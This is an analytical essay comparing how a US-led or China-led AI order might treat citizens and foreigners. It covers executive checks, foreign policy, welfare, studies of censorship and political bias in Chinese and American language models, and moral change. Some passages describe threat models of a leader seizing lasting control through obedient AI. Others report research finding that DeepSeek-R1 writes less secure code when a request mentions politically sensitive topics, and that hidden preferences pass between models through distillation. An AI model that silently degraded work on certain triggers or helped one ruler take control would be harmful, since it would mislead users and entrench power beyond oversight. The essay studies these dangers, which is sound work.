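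Freedom House and V-Dem differ about the size of the American decline partly because they measure different things. Many of Freedom House's questions concern matters that changed little in 2025, such as freedom of worship. V-Dem gives much more weight to whether legislatures and courts restrain the executive, which matters most in judging how far an American victor would be restrained. Even Freedom House gave the United States only two points out of four on whether elected representatives determine policy.

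Both measures rely on judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little decline in democracy worldwide, so the experts might simply have become gloomier. Many academics also dislike Trump. Freedom House has a grievance because the administration's aid cuts affected it, though HeraldNet's *It's a free country* notes that its survey takes no government money. But Little and Meng were writing about the world before 2025, and much of what lowered the American scores is on the public record. Even if the experts were twice as harsh on the United States as they should have been, the gap with China would remain enormous. But the scores describe governments that depend on human officials and soldiers, so they can't show how well either country's institutions would survive without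 those people.

### Xi and his successor

The Party used to have some informal checks. After Mao, its top leaders shared power among themselves, usually retired at about 68 and, from 2002, handed over after two five-year terms. Xi has dismantled most of this since 2012. His anti-corruption campaign has punished millions of officials, including Sun Zhengcai, who was widely seen as a possible successor. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the presidency's term limit. The presidency has little power of its own, and Xi's more important posts, as head of the Party and of the military, never had a formal limit. But the vote made it clear that he meant to stay. In 2022 he took a third term as Party leader and filled the top committee with allies.

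In January 2026 China announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, whose father had fought alongside Xi's. That left only Xi and one other man active on a military commission that had started with seven members. Xi presumably still thinks his generals could threaten him, since he keeps purging them.

Xi is 73 and has named no successor. For the Chinese, a leader's death has been the best chance to change course, as it was in 1976. Less than a month after Mao died, the unit that guarded the leadership arrested his widow and three of her radical allies, and within a few years Deng was in charge. Guards that kept obeying Mao's last instructions would have protected the radicals. Xi may also live a long time. In September 2025 a live microphone caught him telling Vladimir Putin that people might reach 150 this century.

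### How many chances Americans would get

Defenders of an American lead can reply that nobody could seize control of the United States overnight. A president who wanted to rule for life would have to automate the army, bypass Congress, defy the courts and cancel or rig an election, and Americans could resist at every stage. If they had four independent chances to stop him, each with even odds, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 94%.

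The checks on an American victor probably aren't independent, because an army that obeyed only the president would let him ignore judges, governors and election results all at once. The checks also need time to work. If AI took ten years to become powerful enough for a takeover, Americans would vote in five congressional elections and two or three presidential ones first, but if it took a year, they might not vote at all. The American system therefore has a large advantage over China's if AI develops slowly, and a much smaller one if the decisive period falls within a single presidency.

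Regular elections also create a danger. Each one lets voters remove a bad president, but it may also give control of the AI to a worse one, who could end free elections for good. If each four-year term carried a 1% chance of that, the chance that it would have happened would pass 50% in less than 300 years. Engineers might permanently solve the problem of AI escaping control, but the danger from the people in charge would return with every new president as long as the AI obeyed whoever held the office.

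Americans could use their early chances to change what the AI obeys. Congress pays for the military's systems, so it could refuse to fund any that would carry out an order a court had forbidden, or any whose records only the president could see. It would have to do this before the president could do without its money, and in 2025 it failed to protect its control over spending. Members of China's Politburo have just as much reason to fear an AI that obeys only Xi, but after so many purges, proposing a rule against one would take courage.

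## How each power would treat foreigners and share wealth

A law that made the AI obey American courts would do little for a teacher in Lagos, who can't vote for Congress and would struggle to get a hearing in those courts. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. asked about people like her, citizens of neither power, but many replies compared how the two governments treat their own people.

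### No vote in either capital

Elected politicians try not to hurt people who can vote them out. They lose votes for hurting foreigners only if their own voters object, and voters object most when a policy hurts them too. Americans turned against the Iraq war as nearly 3,000 of their own troops died, and in November 2006 they took control of Congress away from the president's party. Many more Iraqis had died by then. An army of machines would spare American soldiers, so a future president could fight such a war with much less risk of becoming unpopular.

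American courts also do less for foreigners. At the end of 2003 Macedonian police mistook Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, for a terrorist suspect. They handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for about four months. When he sued, the government said a trial would expose state secrets, and the courts dismissed his case. Foreigners do sometimes win. In 2008 the Supreme Court let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, though the first had arrived more than six years earlier.

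Immigration gives foreigners some influence in America that they almost entirely lack in China. One commenter in the 2025 thread pointed out that people nearly everywhere share a heritage with some Americans, who tend to feel warmly about their ancestral country. About one in seven US residents was born abroad, and hundreds of thousands of immigrants become citizens and voters each year. China's 2020 census found about 850,000 foreigners among 1.4 billion people, and the country naturalises hardly anyone. But the Trump administration has made immigrating to America harder and cut the refugee limit to 7,500 for the 2026 fiscal year.

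### Two records since 1990

The United States has fought far more wars than China. It led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and in 1999 it bombed Serbia to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. It kept troops in Afghanistan for 20 years and invaded Iraq in 2003 on the mistaken claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 it seized Venezuela's president, and within weeks it was at war with Iran. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the wars after September 11 directly killed more than 900,000 people, including fighters and people killed by all sides.

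China hasn't fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it has used force in smaller ways. In 1995 it occupied Mischief Reef, near the Philippines. It later built bases on artificial islands and rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their disputed border, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. China also threatens to take Taiwan by force. The island's 23 million people, whom Beijing doesn't regard as foreigners, would probably be the first to lose self-government if China became dominant.

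Both countries use trade to punish governments that displease them. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and obstructed imports of Australian coal and lobsters. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazil, partly because its courts were trying his ally Jair Bolsonaro for attempting a coup.

American sanctions can also reach individuals almost anywhere, because so many banks and websites depend on the United States. The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes, and neither power is a member. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration had imposed sanctions on eleven of its judges and prosecutors, mostly over cases against Israeli leaders or American troops. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under sanctions, said that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. With AI,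 a government could find and punish thousands of foreign critics in this way. In an AI order, it could also cut them off from the AI they needed for work or medical care.

China is more likely to go after the critics themselves. In October 2015 Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who published gossipy books about Chinese leaders in Hong Kong, disappeared from his holiday home in Thailand. He turned up in Chinese custody, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Like el-Masri, he was detained despite holding a European passport.

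The United States has given foreigners much more help than China has. The US government estimates that an AIDS programme George W. Bush started in 2003 has saved around 25 million lives. But foreigners had no way to stop Trump from freezing most aid in January 2025 and closing the main aid agency that July. Researchers projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if they lasted and nobody else filled the gap.

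China has committed more than a trillion dollars to developing countries since 2000, mostly as loans for projects such as railways, ports and power stations. Critics say this lending traps poor countries in debt, and they often cite Sri Lanka, which leased its port at Hambantota to a Chinese company for 99 years in 2017. But Sri Lanka also owed a great deal to other lenders, and it used the lease money to build up its reserves rather than pay off the port's debt.

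The United States has promised to defend about 50 countries, while China has a defence treaty only with North Korea. American allies have generally been free to leave. When the Philippine Senate refused to extend the lease on a huge American naval base in 1991, US forces left the next year, and China took Mischief Reef less than three years later. But in January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs to get Greenland from Denmark, a US ally, before backing down.

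### Restraint or less power

Weakness doesn't seem to be the only reason for China's peacefulness, because China fought more when it was weaker. Between 1950 and 1979, when it was very poor, it fought American forces in Korea and had wars or serious clashes with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. It now has more warships than any other country and hasn't started a war with them. It has also compromised with neighbours too weak to resist. In 2011 it settled a dispute with Tajikistan by accepting less than 4% of the land it had claimed.

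China has only one declared overseas base, in Djibouti, so it couldn't have fought a war like the one in Iraq. It has become more aggressive at sea as its navy has grown. The American record suggests that losing a rival makes a country more willing to use force. The political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted nearly 400 American military interventions since 1776. More than a quarter of them came after the Cold War, though those years make up only about an eighth of the period.

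China's record is therefore some evidence of restraint, but weak evidence of what it would do without a rival. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might not have to fight, because other governments would give in. The number of wars it fought would then be a poor measure of how well it treated people.

### What people elsewhere think

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May. China was more popular than the United States in 25 countries and less popular in six. The table gives the median country's result.

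| Share of people who say that the country ... | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| deserves a favourable view, 2023 (20 countries) | 58% | 32% |
| deserves a favourable view, 2026 (same 20) | 36% | 46% |
| respects its own people's freedoms (36 countries) | 39% | 26% |
| interferes in other countries' affairs (17 middle-income countries) | 75% | 45% |
| is a reliable partner (same 17) | 49% | 69% |

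In *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, Huang attributes the change more to American decline than to a Chinese surge. The United States did lose more (22 points) than China gained (14). The timing was also unfavorable to the United States, which launched its war on Iran with Israel during the survey (Michigan Public, 2026). The American figure could recover under another president as quickly as it fell.

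Counting countries gives Sweden as much weight as India, where 45% of people like the United States and 23% like China. India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea all prefer the United States, and all four have had disputes with China over territory or waters. Canadians and Mexicans now prefer China. People may be warier of the nearest great power, though 90% of Pakistanis like China, which borders their country.

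*Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) found that people in poorer countries tend to like China more than people in richer ones do. In Sri Lanka, the usual example of a victim of Chinese lending, 86% call China a reliable partner and 68% say it interferes in other countries, so many people evidently believe both. The Pew survey didn't ask whom they would trust with a superintelligence, and people who like China as one lender among several might see it very differently if it were the only power left.

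### Common prosperity without welfare

The commenter in the 2025 thread who valued fair shares far more than free speech expected China to build "fully automated luxury communism". China has some advantages in sharing wealth. The state owns the biggest banks and energy companies and all urban land, so it could distribute much of the new wealth without first taking it from private shareholders. It has also shown it can control its tycoons.

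Xi's policy of "common prosperity" aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor by the middle of the century. His speech on it, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), calls for higher rural pensions, more subsidised housing and limits on excessive incomes. But he also tells officials to avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", even when China is richer and the state has much more money, which is close to the situation AI would create.

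In another speech, *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China's Development* (Xi, 2022), Xi blames generous benefits in Latin America for overwhelming public finances and supporting "lazy people". He adds that benefits are hard to cut once people have them. AI could remove the worry about money and make idleness harmless, because nobody's work would be needed. But if Xi considers idleness a moral failing, he would still object to it even if machines did all the work. Chinese people might then get good housing and medical care only if they performed duties the Party invented for them.

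Although a Communist party governs China, income there appears to be shared less equally than in the United States. On the Gini scale, where zero means everyone has the same income and one means a single person has it all, China's official figure has been about 0.47. The American figure after taxes and benefits is about 0.39, though the two countries measure incomes differently. The United States also spends about twice the share of national income that China does on pensions, health care and other benefits, which is easier because it is much richer per person.

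The pension scheme that covers most rural people in China pays an average of about $35 a month, and Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg call its benefits "currently inadequate" in *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China* (2026). The IMF sees room for higher benefits and wider coverage, and for giving urban status to 200 million rural migrants, in *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (2026). While other governments sent people money during the pandemic, Xi held back because he feared that cash handouts would set a precedent that could hurt the Party, according to Bloomberg's *Xi's AI Nightmare Is an Out-of-Control Welfare State* (2026).

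The closest precedent for people losing their economic usefulness under the Party came in the late 1990s, when it laid off nearly 30 million workers from state companies. Many got small allowances or none. When laid-off workers in the city of Liaoyang protested in 2002, the authorities jailed two of the leaders. Over the following decade the Party greatly extended health insurance and pensions, partly because it worried about unrest. If AI made the Party secure, it would have less reason to worry, and Xu's findings on surveillance and welfare spending support this.

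### Workers who beat AI in court

Chinese courts have recently protected some workers from AI. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a man surnamed Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,600). When the models took over his job, his employer offered him another at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused it.

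Chinese law lets a company end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or a move to another city. The Hangzhou court ruled in April that adopting AI didn't count as such a change, and that the company's offer of another job was unreasonable because it came with a pay cut. In a separate statement reported by Fortune (2026), the court said companies can't unilaterally cut pay or lay people off because of technological progress.

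Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports a similar ruling from Guangzhou. A graphic designer surnamed Wei had received 41,000 yuan when AI replaced him, and the court ordered his employer to pay 35,000 more, for a total of about $11,000. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, says the state lacks both the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

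By May the government had publicised three of these cases, according to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), which describes anxiety about jobs as a growing political problem. In October the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment. They call for better social security for people in irregular work and changes to how income is distributed, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds that officials are to manage the pace of AI in industries that employ many people.

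All this is more than Washington has done to protect workers from AI, but it helps them only by protecting their jobs. Once employers have no use for any human workers, fair-dismissal rules can only delay the loss of wages, and people will need another source of income.

Some people inside China's system argue for more welfare. Lawfare reports that Cai Fang, one of the country's leading labour economists, has argued that AI will increasingly replace all human jobs and that Beijing should explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In a front-page article in the Central Party School's newspaper in June, he proposed an unconditional pension for every old person and said that basic income could guide other reforms (the text is in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*). The Party let him make this case to its own officials, so Xi's dislike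 of welfare may not settle its policy. But Cai can only advise, and no Chinese party can campaign on his proposals.

### What American voters could demand

Without redistribution, most of the gains from AI in the United States would go to shareholders, and the richest tenth of households own almost nine-tenths of the shares. The commenter who favoured China said American workers' wages had stagnated for 50 years while the rich grew richer, but that leaves out government benefits. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the poorest fifth's income after taxes and benefits roughly doubled between 1979 and 2019, and much of the gain came from public health insurance. Incomes at the top grew much faster.

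Voters have won large benefits during economic crises. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and two years later Congress created Social Security, which now pays about 70 million people. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief package that sent most adults $1,200. In the 2025 thread, another commenter expected mass unemployment to change American politics so quickly that the country might adopt a basic income and remain capitalist only in name, much as China kept the language of socialism after Mao.

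The United States has precedents for a basic income. The House of Representatives passed Richard Nixon's plan for a guaranteed family income in 1970, but the Senate did not pass it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Sam Altman helped fund an experiment that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked only about an hour a week less than a comparison group.

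But American politicians can dislike idleness as much as Xi does. In 2021 Congress made monthly payments to most families with children, and child poverty fell to a record low. It let the payments lapse after six months, and child poverty more than doubled the next year. A July 2025 law will require many adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep their public health insurance. These measures mainly affect a poorer minority. If AI left most people unemployed, politicians would find them much harder to ignore, as long as elections still worked.

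### People nobody needs

Rulers can be generous to people who don't work and can't vote. Qatar's ruling family lives on gas revenue and needs little of its citizens' labour, yet it gives them free health care, education and well-paid government jobs. Equatorial Guinea also grew rich from oil, but its ruling family kept much of the money and most people stayed poor. The outcomes differed largely because the rulers made different choices. If AI did all the work, Chinese citizens would likewise depend on what the Party chose to do, while Americans would still have their votes.

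Foreigners would be in the weakest position under either power. Most people in Qatar, for example, are migrant workers, who get almost none of the benefits citizens get even though the country needs their labour. American voters might demand a basic income for themselves and feel no duty to extend it to Nigeria. China's common prosperity policy doesn't cover Nigerians either, since Xi's speech on it concerns only China's 1.4 billion people.

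If AI creates enough wealth, foreigners could live well on a tiny share of the leading power's income. Before the 2025 cuts, American aid came to about 0.2% of national income, or roughly $10 a year for each person who is neither American nor Chinese. If the American economy grew a thousandfold and the share stayed the same, each of them would get about $10,000 a year, and machines would have made most goods cheaper. China gives a smaller share, but the same reasoning applies. Whether the leading power gave anything at all would affect foreigners' living standards much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 0.2%.

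A generous allowance doesn't give people a say in how they are governed. Kuwaitis have long had some of the world's most generous benefits, and they had an elected parliament until the emir suspended it in May 2024. The government has since taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, who had no elected representatives left to object. Many were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage, and some also lost pensions and other benefits.

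Other countries still have things that both powers need. The Netherlands, for example, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. In return for supplying them, it could ask for a permanent share of the profits from AI or a vote on how the leading power uses AI. Such a deal would be worth most if the Dutch kept the means to enforce it, because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises as easily as China broke its promises about Hong Kong.

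## The political values trained into Chinese and American AI

A future leader could break any promise a predecessor made to foreigners. The opinions trained into an AI might last longer, especially if it taught children and advised ministers in dozens of countries. Suppose a girl in Nairobi learns history from a Chinese model that won't discuss the Tiananmen killings. If she writes textbooks decades later with a newer version of the same model, her readers may not learn about the killings either.

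### How a model gets its opinions

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns attitudes from this text as well as facts and grammar. If most of the text about a politician is admiring, the model will most likely produce admiring sentences about that politician.

The developers then train the model on feedback. People, or another AI, score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so whoever writes the scoring rules has a lot of influence. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes a model built to express China's mainstream values, which was tested using a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba as the judge. An answer got five points if it fully fitted those values and took China's point of view, and one point if it contradicted them or was false. Developers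 could use the same rules in training.

Some companies also write down principles for a model to follow. Anthropic has a long document it calls a constitution, which its model Claude uses to write training examples and rank possible answers. Finally, companies run the finished model with hidden instructions and with filters that block certain questions or delete certain answers. The filters aren't part of the model, so anyone who downloads it and runs it on their own computer runs it without them.

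A government with power over an AI company can influence all of this, and it can also influence the training text of companies it has no power over. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web pages for wording from newspaper articles scripted by the Party's propaganda department and from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 1.6% of the pages matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of this material.

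Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, a fairly small model from the American company Meta, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. After 64,000, it answered that China was a democracy, whereas the original model had answered that China was an autocracy.

### What each government requires

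China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. These bans matter more in practice, because the official list of core socialist values includes freedom and democracy. Providers must use lawful training data and retrain models that produce illegal content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm before launch. By November 2025, providers had registered 611 services, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

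A technical standard added numerical thresholds for refusals in 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. A model must refuse at least 95% of test questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a second set that includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A company therefore can't comply with a model that refuses all political questions.

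China's internet regulator checks AI companies and has changed both what goes into their models and what comes out. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the regulator's report on a campaign between April and July 2025, during which Baichuan stopped using questionable sources of data and two other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content.

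The United States has nothing like this for AI sold to the public. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) reports that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, though the order allows exceptions for national security systems. The order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

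The order itself isn't neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. At the signing, Trump said that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI. A company may still sell a model with those views to other customers, but training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a rule for federal purchases could also change what the public gets. Anthropic's blacklisting in 2026 showed how hard the US government can press a supplier.

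American companies otherwise choose their models' values themselves. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on political disputes and keep its opinions to itself, much as a civil servant would. It should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. A Chinese company would have trouble registering a model trained to refuse the Party. But Anthropic's constitution covers only the models offered to the general public, and the company says it also has specialised models that don't fully fit the constitution.

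### Refusing to answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking most models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely wrong answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some of these mistakes may come from ignorance rather than censorship.

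The refusals probably don't come mainly from the training text. If they did, asking in English should have eliminated most of them, but it made much less difference than switching to an American model. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, though that might be because it came out of a university. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

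A model can refuse to discuss a topic without having an unusual opinion about it, as when a bank's chatbot won't discuss abortion. It is easier to tell silence from disagreement when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1, on 646 topics on which Chinese censors had suppressed articles. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. On 72 others, R1 reasoned about the topic but gave an answer that contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

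Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and treated the result as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers left out words such as "transparency" and "oversight" more often than these answers did. On general topics, they used "innovation" more, which the researchers connect with the language of the Party's newspaper. These differences are weaker evidence than the 72 evasive answers, because two models will word things differently anyway and companies everywhere favour the word "innovation". The evasive answers suggest that R1 learned what not to show users rather than a different view of the subject.

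This kind of training can affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned something the Party considers sensitive. The effect was probably unintended, but if a model like that wrote software for hospitals, a clinic for Tibetans might get less secure software without anyone having ordered it.

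### Repeating the Party's line

Some answers praise China as well as avoiding the question. When asked about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, DeepSeek replied vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to CEPA, an American think tank.

In September 2025, the American testing centre CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants other countries to buy American AI, but its findings are consistent with Pan and Xu's.

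A later test by CAISI weakens the claim that Chinese models have simply absorbed the Party's values. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model that Moonshot released in November 2025. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, but in English with only 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with hardly any. (CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek test, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.) If Kimi had firmly absorbed the Party's view of Taiwan, that view should have appeared in its Arabic answers too. Moonshot seems to have done little more than the regulator required for Chinese readers.

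Other Chinese products loosen their restrictions less abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts. Their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The companies may have added filters to these chatbots that the underlying models lack. Either way, the girl in Nairobi would get whichever version the company chose to export, and the Party could require the stricter one.

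### Different opinions

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, looked for differences of opinion between models without asking the models for their opinions directly. In late 2024 they had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. They then had each model rate, in a new conversation, how positive each of its descriptions was. This avoids a problem with political questionnaires, where small changes in wording can change a model's answers.

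American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. These were only the largest differences among the thousands of people rated. When the researchers reduced all the ratings to a few main dimensions, the largest ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and explained 55% of the variation. The dimension with criticism of China at one end explained 11%.

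Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more positive about people associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more positive about those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was more supportive of central planning, and Alibaba's Qwen was more supportive of disadvantaged groups. An American order would therefore spread different values depending on which company supplied the models, and this might also be true of a Chinese order if the Party kept several companies in business. Buyl and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the differences.

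American models also have a national slant. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score economic and security policies, changing only which government endorsed each policy. The table gives the average approval scores.

| Model | US endorses | EU endorses | China endorses | Russia endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
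| Gemini | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |

DeepSeek was the only model tested without a clear preference for Western endorsements. Some suspicion may be reasonable, since a Russian endorsement of a security policy hints at whom the policy would help. But Gemini scored the same policy 35 points lower because China endorsed it. A Brazilian minister asking an AI model for advice on a Chinese proposal would want to know about that penalty.

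On questions less directly about China, Chinese and American models are often hard to tell apart. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that DeepSeek, even in Chinese, showed about as little support for hierarchy as American models did, though Qwen was closer to the usual picture of Chinese culture. In CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, which tested models on more than 400 foreign policy crises, DeepSeek's choices resembled those of Gemini, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

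Many of these opinions are also unstable. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except DeepSeek agreed that China doesn't respect minority rights. But every model, including DeepSeek, changed its position on at least one topic when the researchers reworded the question. The French model Mistral changed its position on 11 topics.

### Shared text and copied answers

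One reason to expect similar values is that developers in both countries train on much of the same internet. A Chinese model trained on millions of English pages has absorbed a lot of liberal opinion, which may be why Kimi sounded so different in English. Chinese text also influences American models. Waight and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer questions about Chinese politics in both languages, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time. When an AI did the judging, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. On this measure, a user in China who got round the firewall to use an American model would still encounter some of the Party's opinions.

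The other reason is distillation. A model trained on a stronger model's answers picks up some of that model's habits along with its skill. If Chinese companies train their models on American models' answers, the Chinese models should pick up some American values too.

How much of a model's politics distillation passes on depends on which outputs the developer collects. Solutions to algebra problems contain very little politics. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model could pick up another's preference for owls just from lists of numbers the other had written, but generally only when both had started as the same model. Claude and DeepSeek didn't, so hidden preferences probably wouldn't pass between them this way. A developer can also use distillation to teach censorship. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude write politically safe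 replies to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics.

Models that share most of their training can still differ after a little more at the end, as Llama 2 did after training on the scripted articles. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searched Qwen and Llama for patterns of activity that respond to an idea in one model and have no counterpart in the other. It found one in Qwen for Chinese government control, protests and surveillance, and one in Llama for American superiority. This doesn't show that either model approves of the idea, because a model that avoids a subject also has to recognise it.

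Undoing this training may be harder. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance. An answer that leaves out one important fact is much harder to find than a refusal, which is easy to notice and train away.

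For now, training on shared text seems to keep Chinese and American models' answers to most moral questions fairly similar, while regulation makes their answers differ on anything that touches the Communist Party's rule. Those topics come up in a small share of conversations, but they include most of what people would need to know to argue for a different government.

### Systems built for a state

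An AI that ran a police force or a ministry might be quite different from today's public chatbots. China's 2023 rules don't apply to systems that organisations develop and use without offering them to the public. The American order has an exception for national security, and Anthropic's constitution has one for specialised models. Researchers have hardly tested the systems that would matter most in an AI order led by either country.

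The Party would have a good reason to give its own officials a franker model than everyone else gets, because a model trained to leave out bad news would mislead Xi as local officials misled Mao during the Great Leap Forward. With the franker model, the leaders might be able to read an honest account of a famine or a protest that nobody else could find. Tests of public chatbots can't show whether the Party would do this.

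An obedient AI that endorsed human rights in every test would still hand over a list of dissidents if its operator asked. Its opinions would matter more when orders were vague. For example, if two systems were told to "keep the universities calm", one might arrange a meeting with the students and the other might cancel their train tickets.

Whether a model would ever refuse its own government's orders therefore matters more than how it describes Hong Kong politicians. Anthropic at least tries to train such refusals into Claude, which is an advantage for an American order. That advantage would disappear if Washington insisted on models without such refusals, and the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" was a step in that direction.

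Trained values will also last only as long as the people who control the system want them to. Training on a few thousand articles was enough to change Llama 2's answers about China, and a later president or general secretary could retrain a national system. To prevent that, the system's founders would have to put it beyond their successors' control, for example with the self-correcting copies that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

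## Whether morality could keep changing under either power

An AI that preserved its founders' values exactly would preserve their moral mistakes too. In 1750 few people in London or Beijing objected to slavery, and hardly anyone in either city thought women should hold public office. If a government had locked in the values of that time, the acceptance of slavery and the exclusion of women from office might have lasted forever, however comfortable people became. Nobody knows which of today's common beliefs are as bad, but it would be surprising if none were.

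### What a comfortable future might miss

OscarD's case for a US-led order depends on this worry rather than on the Party being cruel. Even if most people lived fairly well under the Party, the best possible future may depend on moral ideas that almost nobody holds yet, and a society whose government polices ideas is less likely to find them.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, gives an example of an unsettled moral question. Engineers may one day create digital minds that never complain and that enjoy serving people, which might be harmless or terribly wrong. If it is wrong, a country where nobody could say so might create billions of these minds while its citizens lived in luxury.

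Moral change has often needed people who were free to organise. In 1787 twelve men met in a London printing shop to form a committee against the slave trade, and five years later about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament. The British government, frightened by the French Revolution, then restricted large political meetings, and the campaign went quiet for years. Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807.

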